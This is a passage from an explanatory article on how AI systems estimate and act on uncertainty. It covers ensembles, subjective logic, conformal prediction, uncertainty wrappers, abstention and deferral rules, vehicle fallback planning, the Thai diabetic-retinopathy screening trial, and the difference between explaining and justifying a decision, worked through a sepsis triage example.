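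The same researchers then drew 20 new datasets from the same source and trained ten networks on each. Predictions varied more across these 200 networks than within an ordinary ensemble, whose members all learn from one dataset. The researchers recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds and checking separately for systematic error. Disagreement within an ensemble is therefore good evidence that a prediction is uncertain, but agreement is only weak evidence that it is reliable.

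Estimates of epistemic uncertainty have mixed results on unfamiliar inputs, where they are supposed to be most useful. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) tested five methods on a fluid-flow problem, using inputs outside the range of the training data. For every method except the deep ensemble, the estimated uncertainty grew with distance from the training data. The errors did not follow that pattern, and the largest error was not at the most distant point.

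Developers often judge an estimate of epistemic uncertainty by whether it detects out-of-distribution inputs. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) tested whether estimates that do this well also identify avoidable error, the part of a model's expected error that a perfect model of the same data would not make. Measuring avoidable error requires knowing how ambiguous each case is, so they used collections in which several people had labelled each picture. On one collection, with about fifty labels per picture, they ranked fourteen methods by each criterion. The correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.18 for unfamiliar pictures fairly similar to the training set and 0.04 for very different ones. On a collection of faces, the correlations were higher, at 0.64 and 0.47. A method chosen because it detects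 unfamiliar inputs well may therefore be poor at identifying avoidable error.

The same problem appears when the input is merely damaged. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) tested MedGemma, a medical model that reads images and text, on images it had classified correctly before the researchers degraded them. On one set of eye photographs, at the noise level the researchers treated as the model's breaking point, it still answered for 65% of the images instead of abstaining. It gave a wrong answer for 38% of all the images, and for 17% it was wrong with low measured uncertainty. A cut-off on uncertainty would therefore have caught only a little over half of the errors. The type of damage also mattered, since the model abstained on 84% of the photographs when the researchers blurred them.

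### Evidential learning and subjective logic

An ensemble's average is easily separated from its spread, which is how the two triage hospitals came to report the same 28.5%. Subjective logic keeps the two together in an "opinion" made up of belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, where

*b* + *d* + *u* = 1

The opinion also includes a base rate *a*, the probability before any evidence. Splitting the uncertain part according to the base rate gives a single probability, *b* + *a* × *u*.

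Opinions can come from counts. If *r* past cases support a claim and *s* count against it, then

*b* = *r*/(*r* + *s* + *W*), *d* = *s*/(*r* + *s* + *W*), *u* = *W*/(*r* + *s* + *W*)

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) explains that the constant *W*, usually 2, controls how quickly uncertainty falls as evidence accumulates. If a hospital has seen 17 patients with a fresh positive test, 8 of whom had sepsis, its uncertainty is 2/19, or about 0.11. After 1,700 patients in the same proportion, it would be about 0.001. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses similar arithmetic to monitor a system in operation. Measurements within a set limit raise confidence in the claim that the system is safe, and measurements outside the limit lower it.

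Evidence from a doubtful source needs discounting. In the formula that *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) gives, one multiplies the source's belief and disbelief by one's own belief that the source is reliable, and everything left over becomes uncertainty. Treat the old test result as a source that deserves a belief of 0.5. If the hospital has so many records that the uncertainty about a fresh positive is practically zero, the calculation is:

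| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Probability of sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh positive test | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0 | 47% |
| Same test, discounted by half | 0.235 | 0.265 | 0.5 | 23.5% + 10% × 0.5 = 28.5% |

The answer is still 28.5%, but it now comes with an uncertainty of 0.5, so anyone who uses the figure later can see how little evidence supports it.

A weakness of this formula is that it adds distrust of the source to uncertainty about the source. A test known to be useless half the time therefore gets the same result as one that has a belief of 0.5 and is otherwise unknown. The Admiralty code gives those two cases different letters. A system that uses this kind of discounting should store the opinion about the source separately from the discounted result.

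Subjective logic can also combine opinions. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) gives the rule for two independent sources, under which uncertainties *u*₁ and *u*₂ become

*u* = *u*₁*u*₂ / (*u*₁ + *u*₂ − *u*₁*u*₂)

When two sources each have an uncertainty of 0.5, a rule that assumes they are independent gives a combined uncertainty of one third. If the second source copied the first, as may have happened at Minab, that reduction is unjustified. *PaTAS* (2025) notes that there are other rules for sources that are not independent. Choosing the right rule requires knowing where each source got its information.

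Counting past cases is impractical when the input is a photograph, since no two are alike. Evidential learning trains a neural network to estimate the amount of evidence for each possible answer, and *Multimodal Learning with Uncertainty Quantification based on Discounted Belief Fusion* (2024) shows how to convert those amounts directly into an opinion. The network processes the input only once, so it needs much less computation than an ensemble. Mena, Pujol and Vitrià (2020), in *Dirichlet Uncertainty Wrappers for Actionable Algorithm Accuracy Accountability and Auditability*, add a similar estimate to commercial models whose internal workings are secret. A second network learns how certain each of the original model's predictions is, so the same 25–25–50 split between three answers can be rated fairly certain for one text and uncertain for another.

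But there are no correct amounts of evidence for the network to learn from, only correct answers. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) compared evidential estimates with how much a model's predictions would vary if developers retrained it on fresh datasets, and found that the two did not match (*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*). The estimates can still help to rank cases from more to less familiar, but their size has no dependable meaning. An uncertainty of 0.5 from such a network is therefore not comparable with 0.5 calculated from patient counts, and combining them in one formula produces a figure that is hard to interpret. Gillis and Trappenberg add that the basic evidential network tends to be overconfident on inputs far from its training data. Some versions correct this by training on examples of strange inputs, which works only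 if the examples resemble those that later arrive.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a probability, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the correct answer. It works with any model. Suppose the hospital wants the set to contain the correct diagnosis 90% of the time and has 99 past patients with fresh tests and known diagnoses, whose data were not used to train the model.

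1. For each past patient, the system calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis. A high score means a bad surprise.
2. It sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as its limit. With the triage figures, the limit comes out at about 0.53, the score of a patient who had sepsis and a positive test and to whom the model had given 47%.
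3. For a new patient, it keeps every diagnosis whose score would be within the limit, which here means any diagnosis with a probability of at least 47%.

A new patient who has just tested positive has a 47% chance of sepsis and a 53% chance of not having it, so the system keeps both possibilities in its answer. This clearly shows that it cannot rule either out.

The guarantee follows from a simple argument about ranks. If the new patient is interchangeable with the 99 earlier ones, the new score is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions, and in 90 of them it is within the limit. In general, for a chosen error rate *α*,

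P(the set contains the true answer) ≥ 1 − *α*

This is true even if the model is bad, although a bad model will produce large and unhelpful sets. The result depends on the cases being exchangeable, which means that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change their joint distribution.

The patient with the twelve-hour-old sample breaks that assumption, because all 99 earlier samples were fresh. The probability of sepsis is 28.5%, below the 47% cut-off, so the system returns only "no sepsis". Among patients like this one, the set would omit the correct diagnosis 28.5% of the time, nearly three times the guaranteed rate. The arrival of COVID-19 patients would break the assumption in the same way.

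Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee is an average over all patients. Since nine in ten similar patients do not have sepsis, a system that returned "no sepsis" for everyone would be right 90% of the time and would miss every patient who needed treatment. The hospital could fix that failure by using past patients with and without sepsis to set separate limits, but it cannot do the same for every combination of age, illness and missing result. Jiménez and colleagues also note that conformal prediction does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, so a large prediction set does not show whether better training data would shrink it.

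### Uncertainty wrappers

If sample age makes results less reliable, designers can measure error rates at different ages. Uncertainty wrappers, developed at the Fraunhofer institute for software engineering in Germany, do the same for any measurable defect in the input. The wrapper is a second program around the model and needs no access to the model's internal workings.

*Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI* (Kläs, 2018) gives the reason for using a second program to estimate whether a model's answer is right. Knowing that a picture has low resolution does not help the model recognise the object in it, so training tends to make the model ignore resolution. But resolution is very useful for making that estimate.

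Kläs divides the causes of error into three. Model fit covers the errors the model makes even on good input. Input quality covers the additional errors from problems such as rain, dirt and gaps. Scope compliance is the probability that the model is being used where its developers intended, which would be low for a model built to read German traffic signs on an American road. The scope can also change over time. For example, Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs in 2017 alone.

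*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes how developers build a wrapper. The developers first list quality factors that might affect the model and find a way to measure each, such as a rain sensor. They run the model on cases with known answers and record where it was wrong. An algorithm then builds a decision tree, a series of questions such as "Is it raining?" and "Is the object more than 15 metres away?", which sorts the cases into groups with similar error rates. The developers use fresh data to calculate an upper limit on the error rate in each group. During operation, the wrapper finds a new case's group and reports that group's limit, adjusted for the probability that the case is out of scope.

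An upper limit is more cautious than the observed rate. If the model made no errors in a group of 200 cases, the observed rate is zero, but a standard calculation at 99.9% confidence gives an upper limit of 3.4%. Small groups therefore get high limits, which show where the wrapper has little data.

*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) evaluates a traffic-sign recognition model using 1,307 series of pictures, each filmed from a car approaching a German sign. The researchers added nine kinds of defect, including haze, motion blur and a steamed-up lens, in combinations based on historical weather and real street locations. The model misread 7.89% of single pictures. Taking a majority vote over the pictures so far reduced this to 5.57% on average, and to 3.69% by the tenth picture. The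 voting was combined with an uncertainty wrapper, which estimates the chance that the model's answer is wrong. For 65.9% of cases, the wrapper put that chance at no more than 0.72%, with 99.9% confidence.

The team also compared ways of combining uncertainty across pictures. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. The wrapper that used earlier pictures scored 0.0356. Always using the most pessimistic estimate scored 0.0588 because it was needlessly cautious. Multiplying the error probabilities scored 0.0490 but was badly overconfident. Multiplying assumes that errors are independent, so two pictures that each have a 10% chance of error get a combined chance of 1%, but if dirt on the lens spoiled the first picture, it probably spoiled the second too.

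*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) tested wrappers on models that identify types of white blood cell, using samples from 100 healthy donors. The wrappers helped more where the models had more room to improve. For natural killer cells, where the model did worst, the best wrapper lowered the Brier score from 0.00511 to 0.00429. B cells and T cells, which the models already identified well, gained little from the more elaborate quality factors. The wrappers also gave a range for the share of each cell type in a sample. This range was usually wider where the model's count was wrong, so staff could use it to decide which samples to check. In one sample, two groups of cells overlapped so much that only new blood or different chemical markers would have separated them, so the wrapper had in effect identified a problem with the input. In another, the range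 was too narrow to include the true share, possibly because cells from the same person are not independent evidence.

The tree's questions have sharp boundaries, so a pedestrian at 14.9 metres and another at 15.1 metres can get very different uncertainties. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother methods on simulated street scenes. All of them softened the jumps, but they were slower and harder to interpret than a single tree.

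The more fundamental objection is that a wrapper accounts only for the quality factors someone listed. In the triage example, a hospital that lists sample age could look up past positive results from samples about twelve hours old. If 60 of 200 such patients had sepsis, the estimate would be 30%, with a 95% range of roughly 24% to 37%, narrower than the 17% to 40% that came from guesswork. But if a laboratory fault spoiled this patient's sample and nobody had listed laboratory faults, the wrapper would place it among the ordinary twelve-hour-old samples and report the same 30%. Only the design's scope check might catch such a case, but both teams left the scope model out of their evaluations and used only data from within the intended scope.

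## Choosing a safe action when the information is poor

The patient in the triage example has a 28.5% chance of sepsis, or between 17% and 40% if the estimate accounts for how little staff know about old samples. To choose an action, the system also needs an estimate of the harm each possible mistake would cause.

### What makes an action safe

An action is safe, given what the system knows, if its expected harm is no higher than that of any alternative and its worst plausible harm stays within a limit people set in advance. Expected harm is the average harm across the possible situations, weighted by their probabilities. Because safety depends on what the system knows when it acts, a good or bad outcome doesn't by itself show whether the action was safe.

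The safe action may not match the most likely answer. If a system reports "no sepsis" for 100 patients like this one, it will be right for 71 or 72 of them, but discharging all 100 would send home 28 or 29 who have sepsis. Waiting also has an expected harm, so doing nothing is not automatically safe.

The limit on the worst harm is there because, in an average, a large enough saving in time or money can outweigh a small chance of death. In *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, Ferreira and Fallahi (2026) avoid this when designing driverless cars. They first discard every design that would lack a necessary function after a fault, and only then compare the costs of the rest.

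### Treat, wait or test again

Suppose that needless treatment costs 1 unit of harm, missed sepsis costs 3, and correct decisions cost nothing. If *p* is the probability of sepsis, then

expected loss of treating = 1 × (1 − *p*)

expected loss of waiting = 3 × *p*

The two expected losses are equal when *p* is 25%, so treatment is better above that threshold. At this patient's 28.5%, treating has an expected loss of 0.71 and waiting has one of 0.86, calculated from the unrounded probability. The system should therefore recommend treatment even though the patient probably does not have sepsis.

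The margin is narrow and depends on the weight given to each error. If missed sepsis had a weight of 2 instead of 3, the threshold would rise to 33% and waiting would be better. The hospital has to choose these weights and be ready to defend them, because no blood test can determine them.

Staff could also take a fresh sample before deciding. Assume that, among patients with the same condition, errors in the new test are unrelated to errors in the old one. Of 1,000 patients like this one, about 285 have sepsis, and the new test finds 228 of them and misses 57. It is also positive in about 71 of the 715 who do not have sepsis. If staff treat only the patients with a positive result, the average loss is

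(57 × 3 + 71 × 1) / 1,000 ≈ 0.24

The best decision without the test had an expected loss of 0.71, so the test reduces the expected loss by 0.47. Decision theorists call this reduction the value of information. The test is worthwhile only if its price and the harm from delay together add less than this to the expected loss. If the delay adds 1 unit of harm for every patient with sepsis whom the test detects, the expected loss rises by 0.23 and the test is still worthwhile. If the delay adds more than about 2 units for each of these patients, staff should start treatment at once.

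Information has no value for a decision it cannot change. If a patient has a 2% chance of sepsis, a positive result would raise the probability to only 14%, still below the threshold for treatment, while a negative result for a patient at 90% would lower it to 67%, still far above the threshold. A repeat test is also less useful if its errors are not independent of the first test's. If a chronic illness causes a false positive, it will probably cause another, and the second result will add little.

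### When the probability is only a range

The range of 17% to 40% includes the treatment threshold, so either treating or waiting could be best. The old result is therefore low-quality information for choosing between them.

One cautious rule is to judge each action at whichever probability in the range is worst for it. Treatment does worst at 17%, where it is most often unnecessary, and waiting does worst at 40%. The table also includes the fresh test, but not its price or the harm from delay.

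| Action | Expected loss at 28.5% | Highest expected loss between 17% and 40% | Worst single outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat now | 0.71 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.86 | 1.19 | 3 |
| Test again, then decide | 0.24 | 0.30 | 3 |

If no test is available, the cautious rule leads to treatment. If one is available, testing is better than both alternatives at every probability in the range, provided that the combined penalty for its price and delay is less than about 0.30. The system can therefore justify a new test without knowing where in the range the patient's probability lies.

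A stricter rule ignores probabilities and ranks actions only by their worst possible outcome. It would require immediate treatment without the test, because a false negative could lead to missed sepsis. It would also require treating every patient with a 1% risk. Strict rules cause similar trouble in robotics. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions the "frozen robot problem", in which a machine guards against so many possible movements by others that it can hardly move. A usable worst-case rule has to exclude some possibilities, and this requires evidence. In the triage example, the range is only as reliable as the staff's estimate of how often old samples are still informative.

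### When to abstain

When nobody can get better information in time, the system may do best to abstain. It can return a blank result, refer the case elsewhere or, if it is a language model, reply that the question cannot be answered from the information given.

Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, gives the conditions under which abstaining is best. Let a correct answer cost 0, a wrong answer 1 and abstention *c*. If the most probable answer has probability *m*, giving that answer has an expected cost of 1 − *m*. Answering is cheaper than abstaining when 1 − *m* < *c*, so the system should answer only if

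*m* > 1 − *c*

No other rule has a lower average loss, because this one picks the option with the lower expected loss in every case. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through a yes-or-no question with *c* = 0.2. The system answers "yes" if the probability is above 80%, "no" if it is below 20%, and abstains in between. It gives the same answer at 88% as at 96%, so rough estimates are good enough for cases far from a threshold.

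The same reasoning works when some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose that referring a triage patient to a senior doctor carries a loss of 0.3, which includes the doctor's time, the delay and the doctor's own errors. Referral is best when treating and waiting would both have an expected loss above 0.3, which is true for any probability between 10% and 70%. The whole range of 17% to 40% is within those limits, so the system should refer this patient if no fresh test is possible. In practice, the loss from referral varies with the patient and the hour. The version of Chow's rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows for this by giving each case its own loss for abstaining.

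A system that abstains more often makes fewer errors, but each further abstention prevents fewer of them. In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, 10 have a 40% chance of error, 20 have a 20% chance and 70 have a 5% chance. Answering all of them produces 11.5 errors on average. Abstaining on the 10 riskiest cases avoids 4 errors. Avoiding another 4 requires abstaining on the next 20 cases, and after that each error avoided requires 20 more abstentions. Chow worked out the general relation between errors and abstentions in 1970, and *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes the same diminishing returns.

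All this assumes that the system's probabilities are right. Chow's rule is optimal only when the probabilities are exact, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says exact probabilities are impossible to obtain in practice. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues showed that the rule performs poorly when the probability estimates contain large errors, and proposed setting a separate threshold for each class. An overconfident model will answer cases it should decline, as MedGemma did with many of the noisy eye photographs.

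*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) divides the gap between real and ideal abstention into five parts: ambiguity in the cases, limits of the model, errors in ranking cases by difficulty, chance variation in small samples, and differences between testing and use. Ranking errors deserve particular attention because temperature scaling does not correct them. For a yes-or-no model, it keeps cases in the same order of confidence, so a model set to answer its most confident 80% will answer the same cases as before.

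### Passing the case to a person

Chow's rule takes the cost of abstaining as given. In deferral, which passes the case to a person or another system, that cost depends on how well the recipient would handle the particular case. Developers can estimate this by training a model on past cases for which they have the outcome and a record of what people decided. The system then defers when

expected loss of the person's decision + cost of asking < expected loss of the system's decision

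Learned deferral can give the opposite result from a simple confidence threshold. Suppose a system errs on 15% of one kind of eye photograph and 30% of another, while nurses err on 5% of the first kind and 40% of the second. A confidence threshold would send nurses the second kind because the system errs on it more often, even though nurses do worse on it than the system. Learned deferral would send them the first kind, if asking them costs little.

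A person is most useful when they have information the system lacks. A nurse at the bedside may notice that the patient has become confused since the blood sample was taken, before any record shows it. A reviewer who sees only the record that misled the system will often make the same mistake, as probably happened with the building in Minab. Estimates of human performance also go out of date when staff change, and they may not hold for a nurse with five times the usual number of cases.

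Designers must also choose what the person sees. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) analyses a scheme in which the system hides any prediction whose uncertainty reaches a set level. This prevents doubtful predictions from swaying the person, but it also withholds any useful evidence they contain.

### Fallback actions in vehicles

A moving car cannot put off a decision while someone investigates, so engineers prepare a fallback action that brings the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as a stop on the hard shoulder. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lists the typical steps as slowing down, pulling over, stopping and switching on the hazard lights.

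Zheng and colleagues define a valid fallback more strictly. The car must reach a minimal risk condition in a finite time, stay in it, and be safe at every moment on the way. Braking to a halt in front of a lorry that cannot stop in time would fail the last requirement.

A fallback needs information and working equipment of its own. Ferreira and Fallahi point out that a car that must keep driving after a fault, even with reduced capability, needs more of its equipment to keep working than one that only has to stop. Zheng and colleagues describe a "blind" stop for a car that has lost all external positioning, which Jonasson and colleagues tested in 2020. The stop uses only wheel-speed and steering sensors.

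Switching to a fallback after a problem appears can be too late. If a car is already going too fast to stop when a hidden vehicle comes into view, no fallback will prevent a crash. Contingency planning deals with this by keeping an escape available before anything goes wrong. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, present a planner that repeats these steps every 0.2 seconds:

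1. It generates possible movements for the car and predicts what the visible road users will most likely do.
2. It calculates every position that visible road users, and any hidden ones, could reach.
3. It discards a movement if it would cause a collision in the likely case, or if full braking afterwards could not avoid every position that others might reach.
4. It carries out the best remaining movement. If none remains, it brakes according to the escape plan it checked in the previous round.

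The car is guaranteed to always have a safe escape. It starts with one, and in each round it either finds a movement that ends with another safe escape or uses the one it already has.

The researchers simulated a car approaching the crest of a hill at about 15 metres per second while its view ahead shrank from 50 metres to 15. With their settings for braking and delay, a car at that speed needs 25.5 metres to stop, so it would have to slow to about 11 metres per second to stop within the 15 metres it could see. A planner that considered only visible vehicles kept its speed and could not stop in time for a stationary car beyond the crest. Adding a safety filter prevented the crash, but the filter braked hard at the last moment even when the road was empty. The new planner slowed down early and did not need emergency braking.

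The guarantee holds only if the car begins with a safe escape, its brakes perform as the model predicts, and the calculated positions include all those that others could reach. In practice the planner leaves out positions that someone could reach only by breaking traffic rules. Zheng and colleagues warn that when other drivers break those rules, the fail-safe manoeuvre might itself cause a collision.

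Nyberg and colleagues also assume that the car correctly detects everything in its line of sight. Their method therefore handles missing information, such as the road behind a bus, but not false information, such as a road that appears clear because the camera is dirty. They suggest treating a strip at the edge of the visible area as hidden, which would help only if the errors fall within it.

Many other fallback methods assume that the car detects a sensor fault immediately. Zheng and colleagues object that real faults often develop gradually, so a car may switch to its fallback late or keep switching back and forth. They describe a method by Yun and Azizan (2026) that avoids abrupt switching by widening the safety margin as epistemic uncertainty grows. But if the uncertainty estimate is too low, the margin will be too small.

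### When stopping creates danger

Tandon and colleagues argue that designers have focused on whether a stopped car will hit something and neglected how it affects everyone else. In early 2026, a robotaxi stopped in the road near a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, and blocked an ambulance until emergency workers moved the car by hand. In San Francisco in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of North Beach and could not clear the road. During a power cut, others stopped where they were, and human drivers had to swerve around them.

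These incidents show that stopping can create danger, but not how often it does. The researchers gathered them from news reports, hearings and court papers, and they acknowledge that companies and public bodies report such events inconsistently. Nobody has compared the incidents with the collisions that stopping prevented. The researchers' account of the Austin case also includes no evidence that the delay caused a death.

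Even so, the incidents show that it is a mistake to treat the risk of stopping as fixed. The risk is low on an empty hard shoulder and very high in front of an ambulance. It also rises when many cars stop for the same reason, because each stopped car takes up space the others need. A planner that calculates the risk to one car at a time will not account for this increase.

Tandon and colleagues propose a remedy in which cars understand and obey people with authority over traffic. One gesture-recognition system correctly identified traffic controllers' signals almost 97% of the time, taking about 0.6 seconds, but only under controlled conditions. Remote operators can also help. The paper mentions a team of 70 on duty at any time, but a citywide power cut could produce more requests at once than they could answer.

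### The eye-screening trial in Thailand

A medical system that refuses to judge a poor photograph seems safer than one that guesses. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed the effects of such refusals in eleven Thai clinics. Nurses there used a Google system to look for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness.

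Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, and patients could wait ten weeks for a specialist to read photographs of their eyes. Google's system could read them in under ten minutes with more than 90% accuracy. Its developers had trained it on high-quality images and set it to reject poor ones. But in the clinics, nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

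Staff told patients with rejected images to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or paid time off. Nurses were frustrated when a rejected photograph looked healthy to them, and some lost time retaking or editing pictures. Slow internet added to the delays. Each upload took 60 to 90 seconds, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, and a nurse at one clinic said they had screened only ten patients in two hours.

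Thailand aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year, or 2.7 million. If the system rejected images from a fifth of them, specialists would have 540,000 extra appointments a year, or 2,700 each. This is only a rough estimate, because the trial counted rejected images, not patients.

*Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* followed 3,567 people whose first screening photographs were unreadable. At their next screening, 62% had no retinopathy, 10% had it, and 28% still had unreadable images. Some of the disease may have developed between screenings, but passing everyone with an unreadable photograph as healthy would probably have missed some cases. Sending them all to a specialist would have meant many needless visits.

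Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that Google's team changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images together with the patient's medical records before deciding whether the patient had to travel. In the terms of the triage example, the team added a step that was less burdensome than a referral and could change the decision.

The system did well on the images it accepted. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) tested it on 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. It found 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for specialists reading the same images, and was about as good as they were at recognising patients without such disease. Clinics referred 31.5% of patients, either because they had signs of disease or poor vision or because their images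 were unreadable.

Accuracy figures can hide the downsides of abstention if researchers leave out the cases a system refuses. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* compared two eye-screening systems using only images that both had accepted, because the screening programme had not supplied the others. In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, researchers excluded 62 of 336 images from one analysis for poor quality, which left 20 of the 183 patients with no images. A hospital choosing such a system needs to know its accuracy on the images it accepts, its rejection rate, and what happens to patients whose images it rejects.

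### Who bears the cost of abstention

Information is poorer for some groups than for others, so a system may abstain more often for those groups. The people in Scotland whose photographs were unreadable were 72 on average, older than those whose screening succeeded. *Unequal Uncertainty* cites research showing that model predictions tend to be least certain for under-represented groups, and that abstention can reduce accuracy for the group that already fares worst.

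Abstaining can lower a model's accuracy on a group if the model tends to be more confident when it is wrong than when it is right. Suppose it would be right about 60 of 100 people but abstains on the 40 it is least confident about. If it would have been right about 30 of those 40, its accuracy on the people it answers for falls from 60% to 50%.

A model can fairly abstain more often for some groups than for others. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined models that predict how pupils will answer mathematics questions. Each model abstained on about 20% of cases. The rate was between 19% and 22% for every gender group, but it rose from 15–18% for younger pupils to 22–29% for older ones, probably because older pupils get harder questions, and the answers to those are harder to predict for anyone.

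*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes a way to protect small groups, for which a model is uncertain because data are scarce. Its method bases predictions for a small group on the larger groups its members belong to, and abstains only when the evidence rules out every consistent prediction. This works if the small group resembles the larger ones. A lung cancer patient from Delhi may not resemble the Americans in the training data, and abstaining could be better for that patient.

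Institutions can also abuse abstention. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* warns that an organisation could use uncertainty as an excuse to put off people it prefers not to serve. Publishing abstention rates and waiting times for each group would make this easier to detect.

Too many referrals can also overwhelm the people who receive them. Before Duke University's hospital system began developing a new sepsis tool in 2016, its staff received so many pop-up sepsis alerts that they learned to dismiss them, according to *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. The Duke team planned to send fewer, better-targeted alerts to rapid-response nurses, who would inform doctors.

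A system can account for this by assigning a higher loss to referral as the queue grows. In the triage example, referral with a loss of 0.3 was the best choice for this patient when no fresh test was available. If a crowded night shift raises that loss above 0.71, treating the patient immediately becomes better. Above 0.75, the system should not refer anyone, because even at the 25% threshold, where the decision is hardest, treating and waiting each have an expected loss of only 0.75.

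## What a grounded justification must contain

In the triage example, no fresh test or senior doctor is available on a crowded night, and the system recommends treating a patient who probably does not have sepsis. The doctor who has to act on this may reasonably ask why. "The model gave 28.5%" is true but not much help, because the doctor can't judge from it whether the number is believable or why such a low number should lead to treatment.

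### Explanation, justification and grounding

An explanation describes what led the system to its output. A justification gives the reasons the decision was right to take, given the evidence and the consequences of error. A claim is grounded if it is based on identified evidence that supports it.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, use a distinction from philosophy to separate explanation from justification. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, and a normative reason is something that counts in favour of the act. In their example, John fears he has caught a blood-borne disease and donates blood because he knows the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result. This reason truly explains his donation, and his plan would work. But the reason does not justify donating, because John also knew that his doctor could test him without putting anyone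 else at risk.

A system can likewise provide one of the three things while another is missing:

| What the system reports | What this provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| It recommended discharge because "no sepsis" was the most probable answer, which is how it really works | A true explanation | A justification, because missed sepsis does more harm than needless treatment |
| In hospital records, 28.5% of patients with this score had sepsis, and treatment is better above 25%, but nobody knows how the network calculates the score | A justification based on past results | An explanation of the score |
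| Treatment is urgent because the patient's temperature has risen to 39.5°C, although nobody has measured it | A reason that would favour treatment if it were true | Grounding |
| The blood test was positive, with a link to the laboratory's record | A grounded claim | A justification for any action |

Babic and colleagues conclude that people affected by automated decisions need a justification, and that they can trust a reliable, justifiable model even if nobody can explain it. They compare this to an appeal court, where the judge considers whether the trial judge's written reasons are sound, not what privately led to the verdict.

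The comparison works less well for a system that will decide thousands of other cases. Suppose a triage system recommends treatment because of a ward code on the patient's form, and a second program then writes a sound medical argument for treating this patient. An appeal judge would find nothing wrong with the argument. But a reader couldn't use it to predict what the system will do for the next patient, who may be just as ill but on a different ward. Nor could the reader tell from it that the age of the blood sample played no part in the recommendation. Babic and colleagues make an exception for a judge who took a bribe, and the ward code is similar because it influences the decision but has no bearing on its merits. A justification for a machine's decision must therefore also explain which evidence actually produced the conclusion.

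### The argument for requiring justification

The case for requiring a justification when information is poor has four steps:

1. People may rely on a decision only if they have good reason to think it sound.
2. A good record earned on good inputs is a weak reason when the present inputs are poor.
3. When inputs are poor, people therefore need a reason specific to the case.
4. A grounded justification supplies one.

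Relying on a decision requires a good reason, but the person relying on it doesn't have to know that reason. Babic and colleagues mention paracetamol, which people trust although scientists do not fully understand how it works. Their trust depends largely on clinical trials and on the institutions that approve drugs. A triage patient can trust the hospital in the same way if someone there has checked the system. In an emergency, the reason can also be modest. Staff are justified in following the system if everything else they could do in time would be worse.

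#### Is a good record enough?

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives true results. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply this view to medical AI. On their account, staff are justified in believing that a chemotherapy dose is right if a reliable system calculated it. Evidence of reliability includes tests against known solutions and experimental data, checks that a result is not a quirk of the model, a history of successful and failed uses, and expert judgement. Durán and Jongsma object that asking for an explanation only moves the problem to another program, because explanations usually come from a program that nobody can fully follow either.

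Others add that doctors have long used treatments whose workings nobody understood, and that choosing an explainable system over a more accurate one will leave some diseases undiagnosed. Buijsman (2026) replies in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that accurate advice does not guarantee good decisions, because people often follow bad advice and ignore good advice. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) likewise argue in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that a system's benefits depend on how doctors and patients interpret its output.

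A more specific problem with poor information is that reliability depends on conditions. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine a model that has correctly learned to suspect severe cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the model still links the postcode to cancer and overdiagnoses people who live there. Some of them have operations they don't need, and this is hard to recognise afterwards.

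An overall accuracy figure can hide the same problem. Suppose a system is right for 90% of patients with fresh samples and 60% of patients with old ones, and 95% of patients have fresh samples. Its overall accuracy is

0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 60% = 88.5%

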